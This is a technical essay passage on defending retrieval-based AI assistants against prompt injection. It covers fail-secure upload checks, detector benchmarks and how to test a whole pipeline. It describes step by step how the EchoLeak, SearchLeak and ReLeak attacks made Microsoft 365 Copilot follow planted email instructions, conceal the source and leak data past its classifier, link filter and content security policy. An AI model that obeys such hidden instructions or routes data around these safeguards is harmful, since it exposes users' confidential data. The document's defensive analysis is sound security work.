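If any of these checks breaks or returns no result, the outcome for that check is quarantine. The application then takes the strictest outcome from all $n$ checks:

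$$d=\max(d_1,\ldots,d_n),\qquad \text{accept}<\text{clean}<\text{quarantine}<\text{reject}.$$

An ordinary quotation passes every check, and the application accepts it. If a file's only problem is a hidden comment, the assistant receives a cleaned copy. If the detector also times out, the outcomes are "clean" and "quarantine", so the file goes to a reviewer. The application rejects a program disguised as a PDF, whatever the detector reports.

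In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) applied the same kind of rule to an agent's actions. Before the agent used a tool, a set of fixed rules checked the request. Each rule could allow it, send it for human review or block it, and the strictest decision applied. Operators could add their own rules for sensitive items such as wallets and email, but an added rule could not override a block from the built-in preset. This restriction would also be useful for uploads, because it would stop a local exception from quietly removing a protection.

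The researchers tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and other services. When the agent used GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% of 169 attacks succeeded without the defence, and none succeeded with the rules and a filter on incoming text. On ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

Zhao and colleagues had written the rules for the kinds of attack in the benchmark, so the zero is not an estimate for new attacks. The rules also covered tool calls, not uploaded files. The result supports combining checks in this way, but it does not measure how well the sample preset would work.

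Because the preset takes the strictest outcome from its checks, one mistaken check is enough to hold a harmless file. If three checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and their errors are independent, the preset holds nearly 3% of them. Each extra check therefore has to catch enough attacks to justify its false alarms.

The preset should also list every check it requires. The application can then compare the list with the results and quarantine any file with a missing result. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to checks that never run, since a file gets in only with a full set of results. The comparison would not catch a classifier that was never connected but still reports "no hits", so the operator also needs the test file.

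Quarantine has to happen before a file enters the collection the assistant searches. Pompelmi's *Secure S3 presigned uploads with malware scanning* warns that other systems may start processing a file as soon as it reaches live storage, which makes the upload harder to undo. It recommends moving only clean files there, keeping suspicious ones in quarantine, and deleting malicious ones or retaining them as evidence. In the purchasing application, the indexing program should have no access to the quarantine area.

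People also need a way to get files out of quarantine. The earlier version of Pompelmi let a reviewer release or delete a file, and recorded who had decided and why. CKEditor logs the reason for a rejection but never shows it to the user. A supplier may need to know that a file was too large, but a message giving the exact phrase that triggered the detector would help an attacker rewrite the file.

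### The case for failing open, and the replies to it

The best argument for failing open is that delays can do harm. A supplier who sends a quotation an hour before a deadline could miss it because of an outage they did not cause. Fail-secure settings also let an attacker block every supplier's files by overloading the checking service, whereas a fail-open application would keep working.

The buyer can usually repair these harms, whereas nobody can undo a leak once a rival has seen the other bids. The application can record when the quotation arrived, so that it counts as on time, and the buyer can read it without the assistant. Quarantine is also less trouble than outright rejection, because the supplier does not have to send the file again.

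Retries can remove most of the random failures. If each check gets a second attempt and the two attempts fail independently, its failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.0025%. The preset then holds fewer than one file per 10,000 instead of 149. The true improvement would be smaller, because a second attempt during an outage will probably fail too. Retries also help expose attacks. If a quotation times out three times while the files before and after it pass, the quotation is a more likely cause than the service.

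If the buyer cannot wait, the application can process the file with reduced permissions. The assistant could summarise the quotation without access to the rival bids, the web or email, so a hidden instruction could not make it leak private prices. The buyer would get the full comparison only after the checks had finished. The application should keep the file out of the shared collection until then, or the file's text could reach a later conversation with full permissions.

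Some checks have a safe fallback that loses little function. If the sanitiser for the assistant's answers crashes, the page can escape the whole answer and display it as plain text. The buyer loses the formatting but can still read the prices. There is no good reason for this sanitiser to fail open, whatever the operator decides about uploads.

Failing open can still be the right choice where little is at stake. Acteon gives the example of an advisory check on an internal process that must not stop because an outside model is unavailable. The same could apply to an assistant that reads only public product manuals and has no tools. Acteon recommends explaining the choice in a configuration comment so that the next operator knows it was deliberate.

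## Gaps between the layers

The sample preset for quotations takes the strictest outcome from six checks. This works only if the checks examine the same text the assistant later receives. Often they don't, because each check examines whatever the previous step passes to it, so an attack can get through even when every check works as its developers intended.

Two layers may examine different versions of a document, as with the PDF whose extracted price differs from the price on the page. A check may run too early or too late. The developers of one layer may also rely on another layer to handle a case it does not cover, as with the upload routes that AISIX left unscreened. Researchers have documented several such failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, chats and files.

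### EchoLeak, from email to permitted domain

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security reported an attack called EchoLeak to Microsoft. An outsider sends an employee an email, and when the employee later asks Copilot a work question, confidential data leaves in the address of an image, without the employee clicking anything. Willison described the attack as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that each additional step got past a different safeguard.

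Copilot first had to retrieve the email, and its retriever searched for relevant passages from any sender. The researchers wrote a long message with sections on onboarding, leave and other staff matters, and repeated the instruction in each section. Once the index had split the email into chunks, one of them was likely to match whatever the employee asked.

Microsoft's injection classifier was meant to stop hostile text before it reached the model. It let the email through because the text never mentioned AI and read like a request to the human recipient. Copilot then followed the request. The email also contained an instruction to the recipient not to refer to it, and Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

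The next safeguard removed external links from answers. It recognised the usual Markdown form, where the address directly follows the link's text, but not the reference style, where the address is on a separate line. The page that displayed the answer supported both, so reference-style links passed through the filter and still worked. Reference-style images passed too, and the browser requests those automatically. A similar gap can arise when a sanitiser and a browser parse the same HTML differently.

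Copilot's content security policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed several Microsoft domains. One belonged to Teams, which had a service that fetched any web address it was given. The researchers put the attacker's address inside a request to that service, so the browser contacted a permitted domain and Microsoft's server passed the data on. A version that used SharePoint also worked, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. The policy and the Teams service both worked as designed, but the policy protected the data only if no permitted domain forwarded requests.

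Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, reports that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that customers can now restrict its use of external messages in some contexts. Even when links are stripped from emails, the model can compose one itself, so the filter on its answers must still recognise every form of link that the page can display.

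Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should stop which step. They expect a strict content security policy, an allowlist of addresses, a signed image proxy or human approval to stop the automatic leak, but they did not test any of these. Copilot already had a content security policy, so a strict one would have to exclude domains that fetch other addresses. In their table, they mark using only internal sources by default as failing against the leak, but in their text they write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used outside emails to answer questions about internal projects. The claim in the text is more convincing, because Copilot would then never receive the email's instructions.

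### The leak through Bing's image search

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a leak from Copilot's enterprise search that began with a crafted link rather than a document. The link led to Microsoft's own site and contained a search query. Copilot treated the query as a prompt, so one click made it search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into an image address.

Document checks could not have stopped this attack, because it didn't involve a document. Marking retrieved text as untrusted would not have helped either, because the instruction arrived through a link as the user's own request. The threat model for uploads assumes that the attacker does not control the user's request. That assumption is false for an application that accepts prompts through links, however carefully it handles files.

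To guard against HTML in answers, Copilot wrapped each finished answer in a code block so that the browser would show tags as text. But the page displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the answer was wrapped.

The content security policy allowed Bing, whose image search accepts a picture's address and has Bing's servers fetch the picture. As with Teams in EchoLeak, the browser contacted a permitted Microsoft domain, and a server behind that domain contacted the attacker.

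Varonis notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Fixing any one would have stopped it, but attackers could still have used the other two in a different attack. Varonis advises developers to sanitise answers as they are displayed, and to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for data to leave. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings, and that customers had nothing to install.

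The severity scores differ again. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 because the victim has to click, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, judging that no user interaction was needed.

### ReLeak

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Copilot that start with an email and need no click. The research team, now part of Cato Networks, is the successor to the one that found EchoLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three routes for taking data out: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. A documented block on outbound traffic from the code sandbox failed.

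*ReLeak* (Nexo Causal, 2026) reports that the image attack sent the data through Bing. Microsoft patched the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, so its June fix had not closed every route through Bing. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign", but Cato's researchers built the attacks themselves and know of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

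### Adding a detector to cleaning

These incidents show how attacks pass between layers, but not how often. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, measured how cleaning and detection work together. Their November 2026 study used decision models, which answer fixed questions about a text with scores and don't generate text. The main detector, Kev-4B, scored each retrieved passage on whether it instructed an AI and whether it was filler or misleading, and the application dropped passages with high scores.

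The researchers built forum pages from 1,000 Reddit questions and inserted harmless instructions, such as adding a marker word or promoting a product. They placed the instructions in nine carriers, including visible text, hidden spans, alt text, look-alike letters and code blocks. Llama 3.1 8B answered from the five best passages and was prompted not to follow instructions in them. The pipeline retrieved the altered page for 986 questions, and the success rates below cover only those questions.

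Cleaning here means sanitisation, normalisation and a prompt asking the model to cite a source for every sentence. The third column shows what share of the harmless retrieved pages containing instructions for people, such as how-to guides, the application dropped.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless instruction pages dropped | Clean questions addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | – | 87.3% |
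| Cleaning | 13.6% | – | 85.6% |
| Kev alone | 16.8% | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| Cleaning and Kev | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
| Cleaning and Kev, lower threshold | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| Cleaning and a 70B language-model judge | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

Kev took 76 milliseconds per passage and cost about a tenth as much as the judge. It wrongly dropped 4 of 186 harmless instruction pages, but the 186 pages came from only eight templates, so the rate could be quite different on real manuals or quotations. The answers agreed with the top-voted human reply about as often with Kev as without it. The judge stopped more attacks than Kev, but it repeated the injected marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies about attack pages. An application that displays or stores a judge's replies should therefore treat them as untrusted.

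An automatic check counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the marker or otherwise matched the injected behaviour. A language model reviewed the successes in the main configurations and classified about 95% as genuine. Attacks succeeded more often against a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a success rate of 57.4% without defences and 21.7% with cleaning.

Adding citation prompting to sanitisation and normalisation made little difference (13.1% without it, 13.6% with it). The application here did not check the citations, whereas Guo and Wei's application in OpenRAG-Soc regenerated any sentence that lacked one. This could explain why the earlier benchmark reached 4.7% with its version of citation prompting, although the pages and models also differed.

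The researchers also had a 70B model rewrite the instruction on 200 pages up to eight times, using Kev's score and the assistant's answer as feedback. The rewrites brought every page's score below the lower threshold of 0.35, but the attack success rate fell from 6.5% with the original wording to 3.5%. The assistant stopped obeying instructions that no longer addressed an AI. This is encouraging for small models, but the EchoLeak email never addressed an AI either, and Copilot followed it. A low score on a polite request is therefore weak evidence that a more capable assistant will ignore it.

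### When cleaning repairs the attack

In the same study, normalisation made one attack much more effective. Without defences, instructions broken up with zero-width characters succeeded on only 1 of 109 pages, because the model could not make sense of them. After normalisation deleted the characters, the instructions succeeded on 35 of 109. Those 35 were roughly a quarter of the 134 attacks that survived cleaning.

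Guo and Wei had found the opposite in OpenRAG-Soc, where normalisation cut the success of zero-width attacks by about two thirds. Their models could evidently still read many of the altered instructions, so normalisation had less to repair. Neither result shows what would happen with another model or another way of inserting the characters, so operators need to test the text with and without normalisation on the assistant they use.

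It is safer to run a detector after the last step that changes the text. In the sample preset, a quotation with invisible characters gets the outcome "clean", so the detector has to score the cleaned copy. If it scores only the original, it may pass a garbled sentence that the next step turns into a readable instruction. Leaving the characters in doesn't solve the problem, because they also hide phrases from filters.

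However, detectors benefit from seeing the original document. Ghadamyari and Habibi measured the chance that a detector scores a random attack passage above a random non-attack passage; guessing would give 50%. The decision model Kev achieved 94% on a page's HTML and 87% on its plain text. Two other decision models also did better on HTML, with 85% against 81% and 75% against 63%. HTML preserves signs that text is hidden, although part of the advantage may come from the HTML version covering more of the page.

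Running the detector twice would address both problems. It could score the raw page for signs of concealment, then the final text for instructions, and the application would act on the higher score. The study did not test this, and a second check adds false alarms and delay.

A filter's position also matters in retrieval. In a separate test with 200 questions, two thirds of the candidate pages were misleading AI-written clickbait, and the assistant answered 28% of questions correctly without a filter. Filtering the ten retrieved pages removed nearly all the fakes but left fewer than one page per question on average, and accuracy fell to 23%. When the researchers instead filtered the candidates, using the same question about misleading text, and then picked the best ten, accuracy rose to 83%, almost the same as with no fake pages (84%).

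The detector's design leaves two gaps. It fails open, letting through any passage without a score. The detector also examines at most 8,000 characters, so on a long page the assistant could receive a chunk containing an instruction that the detector did not check. The study did not test either case. The application could close both gaps by withholding any text that lacks a score.

### Multiplying miss rates

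Developers often estimate the strength of combined layers by multiplying their miss rates. Multiplying 13.6% by 16.8% gives 2.3%, but this is wrong even if the layers are independent, because it counts the model's own resistance twice. Only 27.9% of attacks succeed without any defence. Cleaning leaves 13.6/27.9 of those, and Kev leaves 16.8/27.9. If Kev stops the same share of attacks after cleaning as before, the combined rate should be

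$$27.9\%\times\frac{13.6}{27.9}\times\frac{16.8}{27.9}\approx 8.2\%.$$

The observed rate was 5.7% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 7.2%). The prediction also has some sampling error, but the two layers seem to work better together than they would if they were independent.

Cleaning and Kev stop different attacks. Cleaning reduced every hidden carrier to zero, but left visible instructions, look-alike letters and code blocks almost untouched. Kev is good at recognising visible instructions addressed to an AI. It reduced successful attacks by 40% on its own, and by 58% among those left after cleaning.

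The same calculation for the study's other detectors gives the opposite result:

| Detector | Success rate alone | Predicted with cleaning | Observed with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 16.8% | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 15.6% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Laya | 13.3% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Kev let through the most attacks when used alone but the fewest when combined with the other layers. The other two detectors apparently caught many attacks that cleaning would have removed anyway. An operator who chose a detector by its score when used alone would have picked Laya, which also dropped 19.9% of the harmless instruction pages. Ghadamyari and Habibi call their word-frequency classifier weak, so the comparison provides little evidence about such classifiers in general. It does show that the useful measure of a detector is how many attacks it stops after the other layers have run.

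If layers only stop attacks, the attack success rate with both cleaning and Kev must lie between 2.5% and 13.6%. The rate is lowest if the two miss as few of the same attacks as possible, and highest if Kev catches nothing that cleaning misses. The zero-width result violates the assumption, because cleaning made some attacks succeed that had failed without it.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous when an attacker can choose how to word an attack. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, such as those worded as polite business requests, 10% get past, and an attacker who knows this can use that wording every time. Adding a third detector trained on similar examples may not help. An egress filter that blocks all outside addresses is more likely to help against a leak, because its decision does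 not depend on the request's wording.

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three layers. The message layer screens the user's message. The document layer marks the source of each piece of text and scans retrieved documents for known phrases. The answer layer checks the answer for leaks and forbidden behaviour. Averaged over three models, attacks succeeded in 71.4% of cases without defences, 44.2% with only the message layer, 51.8% with only the document layer and 38.6% with only the answer layer.

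| Layers | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Message and document | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Message and answer | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Document and answer | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| All three | 17.3% | 11.3% |

The document and answer layers complement each other, while the message and answer layers overlap slightly. The message and answer layers share a language component that compares meanings, which may give them some of the same weaknesses. But the test used only 284 attacks per model, so a difference of 2.8 percentage points is about eight attacks and could be due to chance.

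The three layers together reduced the rate by 60.1 percentage points, less than the 79.6-point sum of their separate reductions. Ahmed and colleagues, who report these figures, state that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones, but it could not have done so, because that sum is larger than the starting rate.

The layers' false-positive rates are also hard to reconcile. The message layer alone blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless queries, but all three layers together did so for only 4.8%. Adding layers should not lower the rate, because any harmless query the message layer blocks or alters still counts as a false positive. The explanation offered is that the document layer removes injections before they reach the answer layer, but harmless queries contain no injections to remove.

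The framework has a more practical gap for uploads because its trained classifier examines only the user's message. It checks retrieved documents against a short list of patterns, on the assumption that the answer check will catch the rest. Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, eight were suggestions in documents that were too indirect to match the patterns. The polite line in the supplier's quotation is the same kind of attack.

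### When "flagged" counts as "blocked"

Results for layered defences also depend on what counts as stopping an attack. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which checks text for assistants connected to outside tools and can allow it, refer it to a person or block it. They examined its recorded decisions on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious.

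| What counts as a detection | Malicious texts detected | Harmless texts wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Referred or blocked | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocked only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

Both rows describe the same run. The system blocked only 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total, to a person. Combining the detection rate from the first row with the false-positive rate from the second would describe performance the system did not achieve.

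The 68.5% is high partly because most of the test texts were malicious. The system referred about 10% of the harmless texts (155 of 1,521) to a reviewer. At that rate, an operator who receives 10,000 mostly harmless quotations and spends three minutes on each referred file would still need about 50 hours to review them. The detection rate also holds only if the reviewer decides correctly, which the audit did not measure.

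Adding a language-model review changed 1,492 referrals into blocks. The first row stayed the same because it counts referrals and blocks the same way. A report that gives only that row would therefore omit the added layer's main benefit, a much shorter queue, and its main drawback, a rise in wrongly blocked harmless texts from 23 to 72.

CASCADE's last layer is an output filter that looks for passwords, keys and similar secrets in answers. The test set contained no answers, so the software gave the filter the first 100 characters of each input instead. In the run without the language-model review, the filter blocked 27 texts, of which 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. No other harmless texts were blocked in that run, so the 1.51% false-positive rate comes entirely from using the output filter on inputs and doesn't measure the detector's performance.

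Inputs alone cannot test an outbound filter, because a leak appears only in the model's answer. A hostile quotation, for example, contains no rival prices, and the answer will include them only if the assistant has access to them and follows the quotation's instruction. A harmless question may also contain the word "password" when its answer contains no secret. A proper test needs answers from a pipeline with planted secrets, including some where the attack worked, and harmless answers on similar subjects.

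The records also show that the rule for blocking high-scoring texts blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the remaining 4,952, a change that average scores would have hidden. The software used different thresholds while warming up, so it blocked twelve malicious texts early on but only referred identical copies that appeared later. A successful test just after a restart therefore does not show how a pipeline will treat the same file an hour later.

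About two thirds of the test texts were inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper contained either only malicious or only harmless texts. A rule that recognised just the malicious wrappers would detect 73% of all attacks with no false alarms. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE flagged 86% of attacks and 21% of harmless texts. Malicious and harmless test texts should therefore use the same layout, or the test may only measure whether a detector recognises the wrapper.

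### Following one marked document

Testing each layer separately would miss most of these failures. An operator can test the whole pipeline by extending Li's method of planting unique strings in a file. The test document would be an ordinary quotation with a different harmless marker in each place that can hold text, such as the small print, a hidden paragraph, a footer, alt text, a code sample and a phrase split by zero-width characters. The operator then uploads it as usual, asks for a comparison and records what every layer received and produced.

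| Stage | What to record | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The extracted text and an image of the page | A visible marker is missing from the text |
| Cleaning | The text before and after | A marker disappears without a log entry |
| Detection | The exact text scored, the score and the threshold | Any part of the text has no score |
| Prompt | The final text sent to the model | It contains a hidden marker, or anything the detector did not examine |
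| Display | The page after each streamed update | A test tag or outside image becomes active, even briefly |
| Network | Requests from the browser and the servers | An address containing a marker reaches the operator's test server |

The most informative comparison is between the text at detection and the text in the prompt, because it would expose a detector that scores only the first 8,000 characters or runs before normalisation. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş likewise recommend evidence that each stage received the input it was designed for, and a record of the score and threshold behind each decision. CASCADE logged a component score but based its decisions on a combined score, so the researchers could not check its thresholds afterwards.

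If the model ignores the test instruction, the test won't reveal faults in the later layers. The operator should therefore repeat it with a stand-in for the model that always returns the same prepared answer. This answer should contain a harmless tag, links in every supported Markdown form and an image hosted on the test server. Sending it in small pieces checks for the timing fault in Copilot's search. To check for the fault that EchoLeak and the Bing leak shared, the operator can find each service on the permitted domains that accepts a web address, submit an address on the test server and see whether a request arrives.

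The operator should also upload the document through every route, right after a restart and again later, and include a long version with the markers near the end. Finally, the operator can run a set of harmless test injections while switching off one layer at a time. If switching off a detector does not change the injections' success rate, the detector adds no protection against those attacks, however well it scores on its own.
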